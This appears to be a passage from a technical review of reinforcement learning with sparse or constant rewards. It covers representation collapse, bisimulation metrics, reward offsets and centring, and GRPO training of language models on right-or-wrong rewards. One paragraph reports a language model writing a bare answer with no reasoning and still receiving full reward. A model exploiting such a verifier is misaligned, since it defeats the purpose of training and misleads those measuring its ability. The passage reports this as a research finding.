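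Pasand and colleagues designed the method for changing targets rather than missing rewards. They analysed how quickly the weights of a linear output layer adapt when the best weights change. Along a direction in which the features have variance σ², the remaining error shrinks over time t in proportion to exp(−2σ²t). If the variances in two directions are 1.9 and 0.1, 2 per cent of the error remains in the first direction at t = 1 and 82 per cent in the second. If both variances are 1, 14 per cent remains in each. Uneven features therefore slow the learning of anything that depends on a low-variance direction. This matters to a learner that has just found its first reward, because it can't know beforehand which direction it will need.

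The researchers added the penalty to PQN, a form of Q-learning that plays many games in parallel. It improved performance on 51 of 57 Atari games, measured by the area under the learning curve. The median improvement was 138 per cent and the mean was 889 per cent, which suggests very large relative gains in some games, perhaps because their starting scores were very low. In the detailed tests, the penalty also raised the rank and reduced the number of dormant units. Gains with PPO were smaller. On a subset of ten games, a version that required equal variance in all directions but not the bell-curve shape helped less.

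An encoder could satisfy the penalty with well-spread but useless features, such as ones that record only random noise on the screen, so another loss still has to determine what the features represent. Pasand and colleagues warn that the method may be poorly suited to tasks with highly structured features.

### Repairs to the bisimulation metric

The metric loss in DBC has the opposite weakness. It specifies which states should have similar representations, but if every reward is the same, it pulls all the representations together. In *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2023) proved that a later version of the metric, which compares the angles between feature vectors, permits the same collapse when every reward is zero.

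Their method, ReBis, keeps the metric loss and adds a second task. It hides blocks of a sequence of frames, encodes what remains, and trains a transformer to fill in the features of the complete frames. A moving-average encoder supplies the targets. The total loss is

L = L_metric + β L_reconstruction

When rewards are always zero, an encoder with constant output still minimises both the metric loss and the reconstruction loss, because the transformer can predict a constant perfectly. ReBis therefore relies on its training dynamics to avoid that solution. Liu and colleagues proved, under assumptions about the data, that every gradient step on the reconstruction loss increases the effective dimension of the predicted features. The proof does not include the metric loss, which pulls features together when rewards are zero, so whether training avoids the constant solution may depend on β.

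ReBis's clearest gain was in the sparse swing-up task, where it scored 518 out of 1,000. SimSR, which uses the metric without the reconstruction task, scored 103, and MLR, which reconstructs hidden features without a reward-based metric, scored 67. When the researchers tested the trained agents with unfamiliar videos in the background, ReBis scored 216 and none of the others exceeded 25. In the pendulum task, which Liu and colleagues also class as sparse, ReBis scored only slightly higher than SimSR, 458 against 446. With only 100,000 steps of experience, ReBis had the best score in 16 of 26 Atari games.

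*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* changes the metric's reward term instead. Its method, TEB, trains a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of the reward in each state. To compare two states, TEB draws a reward from each state's predicted distribution and uses the difference between the draws in place of the difference between the real rewards. Because the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.0001, the average difference is positive even where all rewards are zero. The paper proves that the average distance between states is then positive too, and concludes that this prevents collapse.

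A positive distance need not be a useful one, however. Suppose μ is zero and σ is the same in every state. The average difference between two independent draws is

E|r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ| = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

The result is the same when a state is compared with itself, because the two draws still differ. If D is the distance between any two states, then D = 1.13σ + c_T D, so D = 1.13σ/(1 − c_T). With σ at its minimum and c_T = 0.97, the value used in the robot experiments, D is about 0.004. The theorem holds, but every state is the same distance from itself as from every other state. No encoder can match a nonzero distance between a state and itself, and the equal distances between different states contain no information about which states are alike.

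The random draws may still help in practice. Pushing all states apart, even by the same amount, counteracts collapse, and if σ is larger in unfamiliar states, the distances also become informative. The predictor has another advantage that the proof doesn't use, which is that its training targets add up the rewards of several steps, so one rare reward changes the predictions for the states leading to it. In an experiment on three tasks without an exploration bonus, the metric worked better with predicted rewards than with real ones in most cases. Using only the predicted means would show whether the random draws contributed anything.

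TEB also gives the learner an exploration bonus based on how far a state is from the average of a batch. The bonus has the potential-based form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which the paper cites as proof that adding the bonus doesn't change the best policy. But its Φ depends on the chosen action as well as the state, and the original proof requires Φ to depend only on the state.

The researchers tested TEB on six tasks from MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. The agents learned from images with visual distractions and received sparse rewards. These are the best success rates each method reached, averaged over three runs:

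| Task | TEB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an object out of a hole | 93.1% | 76.1% |
| Pick and place | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Push an object back | 98.4% | 65.0% |
| Close a box | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Pull with a stick | 87.8% | 71.5% |
| Push a coffee mug | 91.7% | 87.0% |

TEB also explored more than the other methods in Maze2D, a set of mazes without rewards. In 100,000 steps it covered 87 per cent of one square maze, compared with 71 per cent for the next best method. In a maze with a bottleneck, it covered 47 per cent, compared with 46 per cent. The agent in these mazes observes its two coordinates directly, and the researchers did not train an encoder with the metric loss. The results therefore support the bonus but do not show whether TEB repairs the features.

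### How much the metric contributes

Metric-based methods usually combine several losses and design choices, so a high score does not show that the metric was responsible. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods with SAC and DeepMDP across 370 combinations of task and distraction. The study removed the intrinsic reward and inverse dynamics from the norm-limited version of DBC to focus on the metric.

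Besides returns, they measured how well each encoder ignored distractions. Let N be the average distance between the features of two randomly chosen observations, and let P be the average distance between two observations of the same underlying state with different distractions. The denoising factor is

(N − P)/(N + P)

If N is 4 and P is 1, the factor is 0.6. An encoder that ignores the distractions completely but still separates states has a factor of 1.

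SimSR did best overall when agents observed the robot's state directly, and RAP did best on most image tasks. DBC consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP, which have no metric loss, were surprisingly strong. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, it performed much worse, which means much of SimSR's success came from a loss unrelated to the metric.

Layer normalisation also mattered. It rescales each feature vector to a standard mean and spread, which stops the vector from shrinking towards zero, although all states could still share one vector. Adding it to DeepMDP raised the return from 168 to 926 in a task where a robot finger turns an object to a small target, and from 31 to 195 in a hopping task. SimSR scored 885 and 234 on the same tasks without layer normalisation.

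The most direct test trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, with data collected by an SAC agent that never used this encoder. In six tasks, the encoder learned to filter out some noise, but it generally learned to filter out more when trained on self-prediction alone. Adding the metric to self-prediction did not generally help. One of the metrics, MICo, had a low denoising factor, which Luo and colleagues link to the positive distance it can assign between a state and itself. TEB's independent draws can also make this distance positive.

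Luo and colleagues' version of DeepMDP differs from the original, whose features collapsed on Atari games. Theirs used a moving-average target, while Ni and colleagues list the original among the methods that let the gradient flow through the target. This may explain part of the difference.

The study varied the distractions but not how often rewards occurred, so it does not show how these methods compare when rewards are absent. The metric itself is unlikely to contribute more in that case, because there would be no reward differences for its reward term to measure.

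### Learning which states lead to a goal

Contrastive goal-reaching discourages collapse by training the network to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states that did not. The learner samples a state s, an action a and a later state g from the same stored episode, along with unrelated states from its memory. One encoder turns s and a into a vector, another turns g into a vector, and the inner product of the two vectors is a score f(s, a, g). Training raises the score for states that followed and lowers it for unrelated states.

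If the network sees equal numbers of both and classifies them as well as possible, the score becomes

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a)/p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of g among the states that follow, and p(g) is its overall frequency. If g follows one action four times as often as average and another half as often, the scores are about 1.39 and −0.69. To reach a goal, the policy chooses the action with the highest score for it. No reward value appears anywhere in the calculation.

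A constant encoder gives every pair the same score, so its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69, per pair. Any encoder that detects a real difference in what happens next gets a lower loss. This loss is a stronger safeguard against collapse than stopping the gradient, because the collapsed solution is no longer a minimum.

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) tested such a learner with one image of the goal and no rewards, demonstrations or intermediate goals. In one task, a robot arm had to move a block from one bin to another. The arm first learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and later to pick it up, all before it had placed the block at the goal. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less.

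The result is surprising because the learner has no examples of actions that lead to the goal until it first reaches it. Its early scores for the goal must come from what the network has learned about other states. The researchers write that the method seems like it should explore terribly, and that they have no clear theory of why it doesn't. The learner does get detailed information about success from a goal image, whereas a learner in Montezuma's Revenge gets no picture of the treasure it is supposed to find.

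### Predictable details that do not matter

Training an encoder without rewards gives it no information about which details matter for a task. Self-prediction readily discards random noise, because nothing in the current state predicts it, but tends to keep a slowly changing background, because its next appearance is easy to predict. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, such a background is a pattern with an eigenvalue close to 1, as is the difference between two rooms. Contrastive learning can also favour irrelevant backgrounds. If every episode has its own background, the network can use it to recognise states from the same episode and learn little about the effects of actions.

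Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, measured how a changed background affects the model DINO-WM. The model predicts the features that a pretrained image encoder extracts, and it plans by searching for actions that lead to the features of a goal image. In a simple maze, it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with the background it had trained on. Its success rate fell to 48 per cent when the same maze had a strong colour gradient behind it.

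Toso and colleagues' remedy was to add a small encoder trained with a bisimulation loss that has no reward term. The loss compares only what happens next, so two views of the same position with different backgrounds should get similar features. But without a reward term, the loss always favours the collapse that DBC risks under constant rewards. They therefore added a penalty that requires the features to vary across a batch. They relaxed the penalty for the direction with the most variation, which in the maze images mostly encoded the background and layout.

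With this encoder, the success rate was 78 per cent on both the original background and the strong colour gradient. The researchers also trained both models on only 1,000 samples of a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. On the unchanged background, DINO-WM succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts and the new model in 36 per cent. Averaged over five visual changes, their success rates fell to roughly 25 and 33 per cent, relative drops of 47.6 and 7.8 per cent.

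## What a fixed amount added to every reward does to a value network, 2022 to 2026

The methods described so far give the encoder something other than reward to learn from. A simpler change is to add the same number to every reward. A constant penalty can greatly speed up the search for a goal when values are stored in a table, but with a neural network, adding a constant can help or ruin learning, depending on its sign, its size and whether the task ends.

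### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Suppose a designer adds c to every reward. In a task that never ends, the return from every state, under every policy, rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of all policies equally, so their ranking stays the same. If an episode ends after N steps, the added value is c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which depends on N. A positive c then rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a negative c rewards it for finishing early.

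Adding or subtracting a constant can change the best policy in the three-cell corridor, where the bottom exit gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. With 0.2 added to every reward, leaving from the bottom cell earns 1.2, but moving up and down forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy never leaves. With 0.5 subtracted from every reward, walking from the top cell to the bottom exit returns −0.545, while leaving at once by the top exit returns −0.5, so the best policy from the top cell is to take the top exit, which originally gave no reward.

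Potential-based shaping offers a fix, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines. Ordinary moves still receive c, but the move that ends the episode receives c/(1 − γ). In the corridor with c = 0.2, leaving from the bottom cell then earns 1 + 2 = 3 and staying forever earns 2, so leaving is better by 1, as it was before c was added. However, every ending now carries a large reward or penalty, which can draw exploration towards any ending or away from all of them.

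### How an offset hides the differences between states

Even where the ranking of policies stays the same, the new values may be harder for a network to learn. With γ = 0.99, adding c = 1 to every reward raises all values by 100. If the values of the available actions differ by about 1, a prediction error of 1 per cent is enough to hide the differences.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, illustrate this with three states, A, B and C, that follow one another in a loop. The move from A to B earns 3 and the other two earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per move. The centred values are what remains after subtracting 1/(1 − γ):

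| γ | Values of A, B and C | Centred values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.1, 3.9, 4.9 | 1.1, −1.1, −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 11.1, 9.0, 10.0 | 1.1, −1.0, 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 101.0, 99.0, 100.0 | 1.0, −1.0, 0.0 |

The gap between A and B stays close to 2 throughout, while the values themselves grow about twentyfold.

A network could store the offset in the bias of its output unit, a single number that it adds to every prediction. But training adjusts this bias together with all the other weights, and Naik and colleagues point out that the bias might not settle at the offset.

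In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks that never end, then trained four standard algorithms, including PPO and SAC. After they subtracted the offset from the scores, 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm performed worse than they had when trained without it. In one version of the cheetah task, the algorithms lost between 55 and 96 per cent of their lead over random play. Subtracting 100 from every reward had similar effects. An offset of 100 is extreme, because the policies trained without it earned only about 4 to 13 per step in that task. The experiment does not show how large an offset has to be to do serious harm.

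An offset can harm PPO even though the policy update uses advantages, from which the offset cancels once the value network has learned it. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) identifies one reason, which is that a standard implementation of PPO applies a single limit to the combined size of the policy and value updates. An offset makes the early value errors very large, so scaling the combined update down to the limit also shrinks the policy's part. If the value part is 100 times as large as the policy part, the policy gets about a hundredth of the permitted step. The researchers had to give the policy and the value separate networks and separate limits.

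### Subtracting the average reward

Reward centring removes the offset so that the network doesn't have to learn it. The learner keeps an estimate R̄ of the average reward and subtracts it in the temporal-difference error:

δ = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

The simplest estimate is a running average of the rewards received. This is accurate when the learner evaluates the policy it follows, but can be wrong when the data come from a different policy. Q-learning, for example, estimates the values of the best policy from data that include exploratory moves. Naik and colleagues give an example with a row of seven states, where stepping off the right end earns 7, stepping off the left end earns 1, and both lead back to the middle. The policy being evaluated goes left or right with equal probability and earns 0.25 per move on average. If the data come from a policy that goes right 70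 per cent of the time, the running average settles at about 0.5. At γ = 0.99, this error makes every value about 25 too low. Without centring, every value would have been about 25 too high, so centring has not made the offset smaller.

They therefore update the average with the temporal-difference error itself:

R̄ ← R̄ + νηδ

where ν sets how fast the estimate moves. This does not remove the whole offset either. In a special case where the best policy visits all N pairs of states and actions equally often, an average reward of r leaves an offset of r/(1 − γ + νN). With ν = 0.01 and N = 100, that is about r, compared with 100r for an uncentred learner at γ = 0.99. It also stays below r however close γ comes to 1.

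In one experiment, Q-learning decided which jobs to admit to a set of servers. Without reward centring, typical value estimates rose from 27 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 to 1,434 at γ = 0.999, and performance deteriorated. With centring, the estimates stayed near zero and performance did not deteriorate even at γ = 1. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward changed learning substantially without centring but very little with it.

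In a game where the learner gains 1 for catching a fruit and loses 1 for dropping it, a linear version of Q-learning worked with large discount factors until the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward. This suggests that the offset, and not just the long horizon, caused much of the difficulty.

On the larger robot tasks, Wan and colleagues found that centring made the algorithms insensitive to offsets. It also raised the algorithms' rewards on the original tasks by an average of 158 per cent for SAC and 9 per cent for PPO, though SAC's average falls to about 7 per cent without one swimming task. Unlike Naik and colleagues, they found that performance still declined somewhat as γ approached 1, so an offset can't be the only difficulty with long horizons.

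Centring is unsuitable for tasks that end. If a learner gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, centring turns every reward into 0, which makes all policies equally good. Centring does not help with a constant reward in an endless task either. The network then has to predict 0 instead of c/(1 − γ), but it can still do so with identical features for every state. Lyle and Rowland's model also predicts that features shrink toward zero when every reward is 0.

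Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, built the cancellation into the network. It takes two states and predicts the difference Δ between their values from the difference between their features. The training target is

(rᵢ − rⱼ) + γΔ(s′ᵢ, s′ⱼ)

so a constant added to both rewards drops out. The end of an episode needs special treatment, because its value is zero by definition and this network can't compare a state with zero. The method fills the gap using the reward observed on the last move. PPO with this value network scored higher than ordinary PPO in 30 of 49 Atari games. The comparison did not include added offsets, so it shows that differences are enough to learn from, but not how much protection they give. In Montezuma's Revenge the new version averaged 1.4 points. If all the rewards a learner meets are equal, the differences between them are zero.

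### Making untried actions look better or worse

A constant added to every reward takes time to show up fully in the value estimates. Suppose every reward is 1, all estimates start at 0, γ is 0.99 and the learner fully updates every state in each round. After n rounds each estimate is 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ), or about 63 after 100 rounds. If the learner instead visits some states more often than others, the estimates for those states change faster, so for a while they look better (or worse, if the reward is −1) only because they have been visited more.

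Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, describe this as a change in the network's initial value estimates. A new network outputs values close to 0. Adding b to every reward shifts the correct values by b/(1 − γ) but not the initial outputs, which is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting the estimates at −b/(1 − γ). With b = −1 and γ = 0.99, the estimates start at 100, giving the network the kind of optimistic initial values that help a tabular learner explore. A positive shift lowers the starting estimates, so the learner prefers what it already knows.

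Unlike a table, a network may lower its estimates for unfamiliar states along with those for familiar ones, which would weaken the effect. Sun and colleagues assume that the network's outputs stay near zero for sufficiently unfamiliar states.

Their clearest evidence comes from a simulated cheetah that earned a reward only when it ran fast enough. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward made learning faster, and adding 0.5 made it slower. Both changes move the values equally far, so the size of the offset can't explain the difference. In a humanoid task, subtracting 5 raised final performance by about 60 per cent, but this result is harder to interpret because good policies there earn about 5 per step, so the shift also roughly centred their rewards.

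In small mazes, a negative shift worked about as well as epsilon-greedy exploration, and in large mazes it worked better. Too large a shift was harmful because the learner spent too long exploring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applied reward shifting to a Double DQN agent that tunes a search algorithm. The original reward appeared to cause too little exploration, and negative shifts helped.

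The theory could also explain a failure of RND, which adds a reward bonus for unfamiliar observations. When Sun and colleagues added RND to DQN in Mountain Car and four small gridworlds, the combination did worse than DQN alone. The bonus is always positive, so it raises the value estimates for states the learner has visited and leaves those for unvisited states near zero. Subtracting 1 or 1.5 from the bonus made the combination do better than DQN alone.

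Another possible reason, however, is that these tasks end at the goal, which also stops any per-step bonus. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the best policy is never to finish when a lasting bonus is just over 0.01 per step. RND's bonus fades, but it could still have rewarded delay early in training.

Caution is useful when the learner has only recorded data and can't test its guesses. Sun and colleagues trained two offline algorithms on 10,000 recorded moves from simulated robots. Positive shifts improved the algorithms' results, and negative shifts made them worse. The best positive shift ranged from 1 to 50 across data sets, and the theory provides no way to choose it.

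### Learning from −1 per step

The best-known constant reward is a penalty of −1 per step until the learner reaches a goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared this penalty with two other rewards in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated two-jointed arm that has to reach a target. One reward depended on the distance to the target, and the other was 1 for every step on the target and 0 elsewhere. They trained SAC 30 times with each reward.

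The constant penalty was the slowest to learn from, and its learning curves varied most. But the final policies trained on it reached a large target about three times as fast and a small one twice as fast. With the small target, they also scored higher on the distance-based reward than policies trained on that reward.

The three versions differed in when episodes ended as well as in their rewards. With the constant penalty, an episode ended only when the arm was on the target and almost still, while episodes in the other two versions always lasted 1,000 steps. Policies trained on those two versions had trouble stopping, but their training also gave less incentive to stop.

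Learning from the penalty depended on how often the untrained policy reached the goal by accident. Vasan and colleagues estimated from their simulations that 10 times in 20,000 steps was enough. SAC trained on batches of 256 stored moves, so at that rate about one batch in eight included an arrival at the goal.

Researchers could make the arm reach its target more often by adjusting the time limit after which it moves to a new starting position. A short limit gives the arm too little time to arrive, and a long one can leave it stuck away from the target. On a real Franka arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 arrivals per 20,000 steps, and a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8. The target stays in place after a time-out and the penalties keep adding up, so the learner can't escape them by waiting for a reset.

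With suitable limits, four robots learned to reach targets from camera images, each using about 1 to 4.5 hours of experience. The researchers had chosen limits above the threshold, so these runs don't show whether learning fails below it. They do show that an encoder can learn from a reward that never changes, since its only training signal was the value loss. As in CartPole, states at different distances from the end of an episode have different values, so the encoder had to tell them apart. The learner can use these differences only after it has reached the goal.

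### Multiplying the rewards instead

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies even in tasks that end. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) increases this number during training, typically by 2 per cent every 100,000 steps, which multiplies rewards by about 1.8 over 3 million steps. Rewards already stored keep their old size, so recent experience has more influence on the updates.

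On 30 Atari games, inflation of 2 per cent raised DQN's average human-normalised score by about 12 per cent. The researchers also trained SAC on eight simulated robot tasks and rescaled the results so that 0 was the worst method on each task and 100 the best:

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rewards shrink by 2 per cent | 36.8 |
| None | 68.6 |
| Rewards grow by 2 per cent | 81.3 |
| Rewards grow by 10 per cent | 46.6 |
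| Learning rate grows by 2 per cent | 59.2 |
| Recent experience sampled more often | 76.8 |

Reward size did affect how many of the network's units went dormant. In the cheetah task, fewer units went dormant the faster the rewards grew, and more went dormant when rewards shrank than when they stayed constant. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates, which shrink as predictions improve unless the rewards grow. This result suggests that the smaller rewards in Moalla and colleagues' masked version of Phoenix may have contributed to the damage there.

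But having fewer dormant units does not explain most of the performance gain. Inflation of 10 per cent left the fewest dormant units but performed much worse than no inflation. Methods designed to revive units generally reduced dormancy further without consistently improving results. Sampling recent experience more often, without changing the rewards, produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

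Inflation also helped tabular Q-learning, which has no units to go dormant. On a slippery grid with a reward only at the goal, the success rate was 48 per cent without inflation and 58 per cent when rewards grew by half every 100,000 steps. But when the researchers added an easily reached goal with a small reward, high inflation made the learner more likely to settle for the small reward. Inflation also can't help a learner find its first reward, because multiplying zero still gives zero.

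## Language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards, 2023 to 2026

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text and then often improve it with reinforcement learning. Because the model has already learned a great deal by then, its search for a first reward differs from that of an untrained learner. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer, for example to a maths problem, and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

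An answer can run to thousands of tokens with a single reward at the end, so the reward is as sparse as in a combination lock. But the model doesn't start by choosing tokens at random. It may solve one problem nine times in ten and another once in a thousand tries, so the difficulty depends on p, the probability that the current model answers a given prompt correctly.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

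Much of the recent research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO needs a value network to supply its baseline, but GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. *DAPO* (2025), which modifies the method, describes the standard version. For each prompt, the steps are:

1. Sample a group of G answers from the current model.
2. Give each answer i a reward rᵢ.
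3. Calculate its advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Make every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.
5. Limit how far the probabilities move in one round, as PPO does, and add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65 and the others have −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the rewards in such a group, which is called a zero-variance group. Adding a constant to every reward does not help, because it cancels in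 step 3.

The G answers are independent samples, so they are all right with probability pᴳ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance of a zero-variance group is the sum:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

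Larger groups help, but the model has to generate more answers, and the problem returns when p is low enough. At p = 0.001, even a group of 128 has an 88 per cent chance of zero variance in its rewards.

### Why the gradient shrinks as well

Even before all the rewards in a group become equal, a very low or very high success rate weakens the gradient. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, derived by how much. Let S be the direction in which to move the weights so that a sampled answer becomes more probable. In a large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Right answers make up a share p of the group and have an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p and have an advantage of −p/√(p(1 − p)). In both cases, the share times the size of the advantage is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

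√(p(1 − p)) × (E[S | right] − E[S | wrong])

The factor in front is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it would be p(1 − p), which is 0.25 and 0.0099 at the same values. The division therefore makes the factor for a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate about 5 times smaller than for one with a 50 per cent success rate, instead of about 25 times smaller. The difference in brackets also varies between prompts, so the factor alone does not determine the size of the update.

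Small groups lose more of the signal. For a group of G answers with k right, the factor is √((k/G)(1 − k/G)), which is zero when the answers are all wrong or all right. At p = 0.01, it averages only about 0.026 over groups of eight. The signal is also intermittent, because 92 per cent of these groups provide none. The rest usually contain a single right answer, which receives a large advantage.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved a more general result. For a reward between −1 and 1, the gradient of a prompt's expected reward is at most

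6LJσ²ᐟ³

where L is the length of the answer, J measures how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to changes in its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. If σ is near zero, so is the gradient, whether the average reward is good or bad. Unlike in the combination lock, the gradient can vanish even if success doesn't require a long series of correct moves. It is enough that the answers the model is likely to give all earn about the same. The result also covers PPO at the start of each round of updates.

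Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in seven text-generation datasets with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the rewards for many prompts had a low average and a near-zero standard deviation. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these prompts. The optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, but this does not raise these prompts' share of it.

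A higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for randomness were not enough to fix this. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, worked better because the model didn't have to find a good answer by itself. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on examples for 1 per cent of the prompts reached 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on examples for all of them.

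### All wrong or all right

Zero-variance groups can be very common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight answers per prompt. The rewards had zero variance in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, or 58.77 per cent. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late.

If every prompt had the same success rate, a rate of either 6 or 94 per cent would produce this share. The share alone therefore does not show whether the model fails at nearly everything or has mastered most of its training problems. Success is a likely reason for the increase during training on MATH, since a model that improves turns all-wrong groups into mixed ones and mixed groups into all-right ones. In the DAPO run, the share of all-right prompts kept growing. Even so, many of the MATH groups may still have been all wrong.

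In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from notes on past conversations. Their single graphics processor had room for only four answers per prompt. At first, an answer earned the task reward only if it matched the reference answer exactly. For several hundred steps, every answer in each group was wrong and this reward stayed at zero, so the model could earn only a small bonus for correct formatting.

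He and colleagues then switched to F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "24 days" and the model answers "about 24 days", two of its three words are correct and none are missing, which gives an F1 of 0.8. By the fifth step, the average task reward was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.03. In the end, however, the best overall scores on two tests rose only slightly, from 0.119 to 0.131 and from 0.141 to 0.155.

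Partial credit restores the gradient, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. If half the answers in a group score 0.20 and half score 0.26, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half were wrong and half right. Some of the resulting updates may reflect differences in wording rather than content.

The choice of remedy depends on whether a group's answers are all wrong or all right. Dropping a prompt that the model always answers correctly usually does little harm, but one it always fails may cover something it still needs to learn.

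### Discarding groups and choosing prompts

DAPO's remedy, called dynamic sampling, discards every group of answers that is all right or all wrong and generates answers to extra prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups had no reward gradient, so the benefit comes from replacing them. At the rate in the MATH run, a batch of 512 prompts would contain about 211 useful ones. Filling the batch with useful prompts would mean sampling about 1,240, or 2.4 times as many.

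DAPO reports training a model with 32 billion parameters and testing it on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent, and several changes raised this to 42. Adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50, though the size of this gain may depend on the changes made before it. With dynamic sampling, training also reached a given score sooner, even though it required generating extra answers. According to the paper, these added little time partly because the longest answers often determine how long generation takes.

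*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling used more compute and did not improve accuracy with groups of eight answers per prompt. However, the paper describes removing individual answers to a prompt, which changes the comparison among those that remain. DAPO removes whole prompts, so this result is weak evidence against DAPO's version of dynamic sampling.

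*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a stronger objection. With a fixed group size, hard prompts are nearly always discarded, so training concentrates on prompts of middling difficulty. The paper instead varies the number of answers sampled for each prompt. This can take a lot of computation, since a prompt with p = 0.01 needs 100 answers on average to produce the first right one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but increases the advantage of right answers to the hard prompts that pass it.

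Giving rare successes more weight is risky because some of them are luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem for which the model wrote "40" with no reasoning and earned the full reward. When the researchers trained a model on one hard problem at a time, its reward on that problem could rise while its accuracy on other problems fell sharply. Training on some hard problems did improve accuracy, but the results varied much more than with easier problems. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset.

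The same paper makes hard problems easier by reversing them. Each rewritten problem gives the original answer but hides one number in the question, and the model has to find that number. A model trained on the original hard problems averaged 30.9 per cent on five maths tests. One trained with the rewritten problems averaged 36.9 per cent, about the same as one trained on the full dataset.

Goldilocks RL avoids generating answers that will probably be useless. For each question, a small language model, the selector, predicts √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the model in training answers correctly. The selector usually picks the question with the highest prediction out of eight candidates, but one time in five it picks at random, so that it also learns from questions it had scored too low. After the model answers, the selector trains on the observed success rate. Unlike methods that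 keep a record for each question, it can score questions the model has never tried, which is useful in a dataset of over 3 million problems.

| Model | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with Goldilocks | Reduction in steps to match GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini | 40.1% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 52.6% | 49% |

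The selector occupied one of eight graphics processors, so the model trained on batches an eighth smaller than GRPO's. The comparison therefore already accounts for the hardware the selector uses. On a smaller dataset of about 50,000 problems, the reduction in steps reached 78 per cent for one model. Questions repeat more often in training on this dataset, and MoPPS, which tracks each question's success rate, beat Goldilocks there with Qwen2.5-7B, 38.9 per cent to 36.0 per cent.

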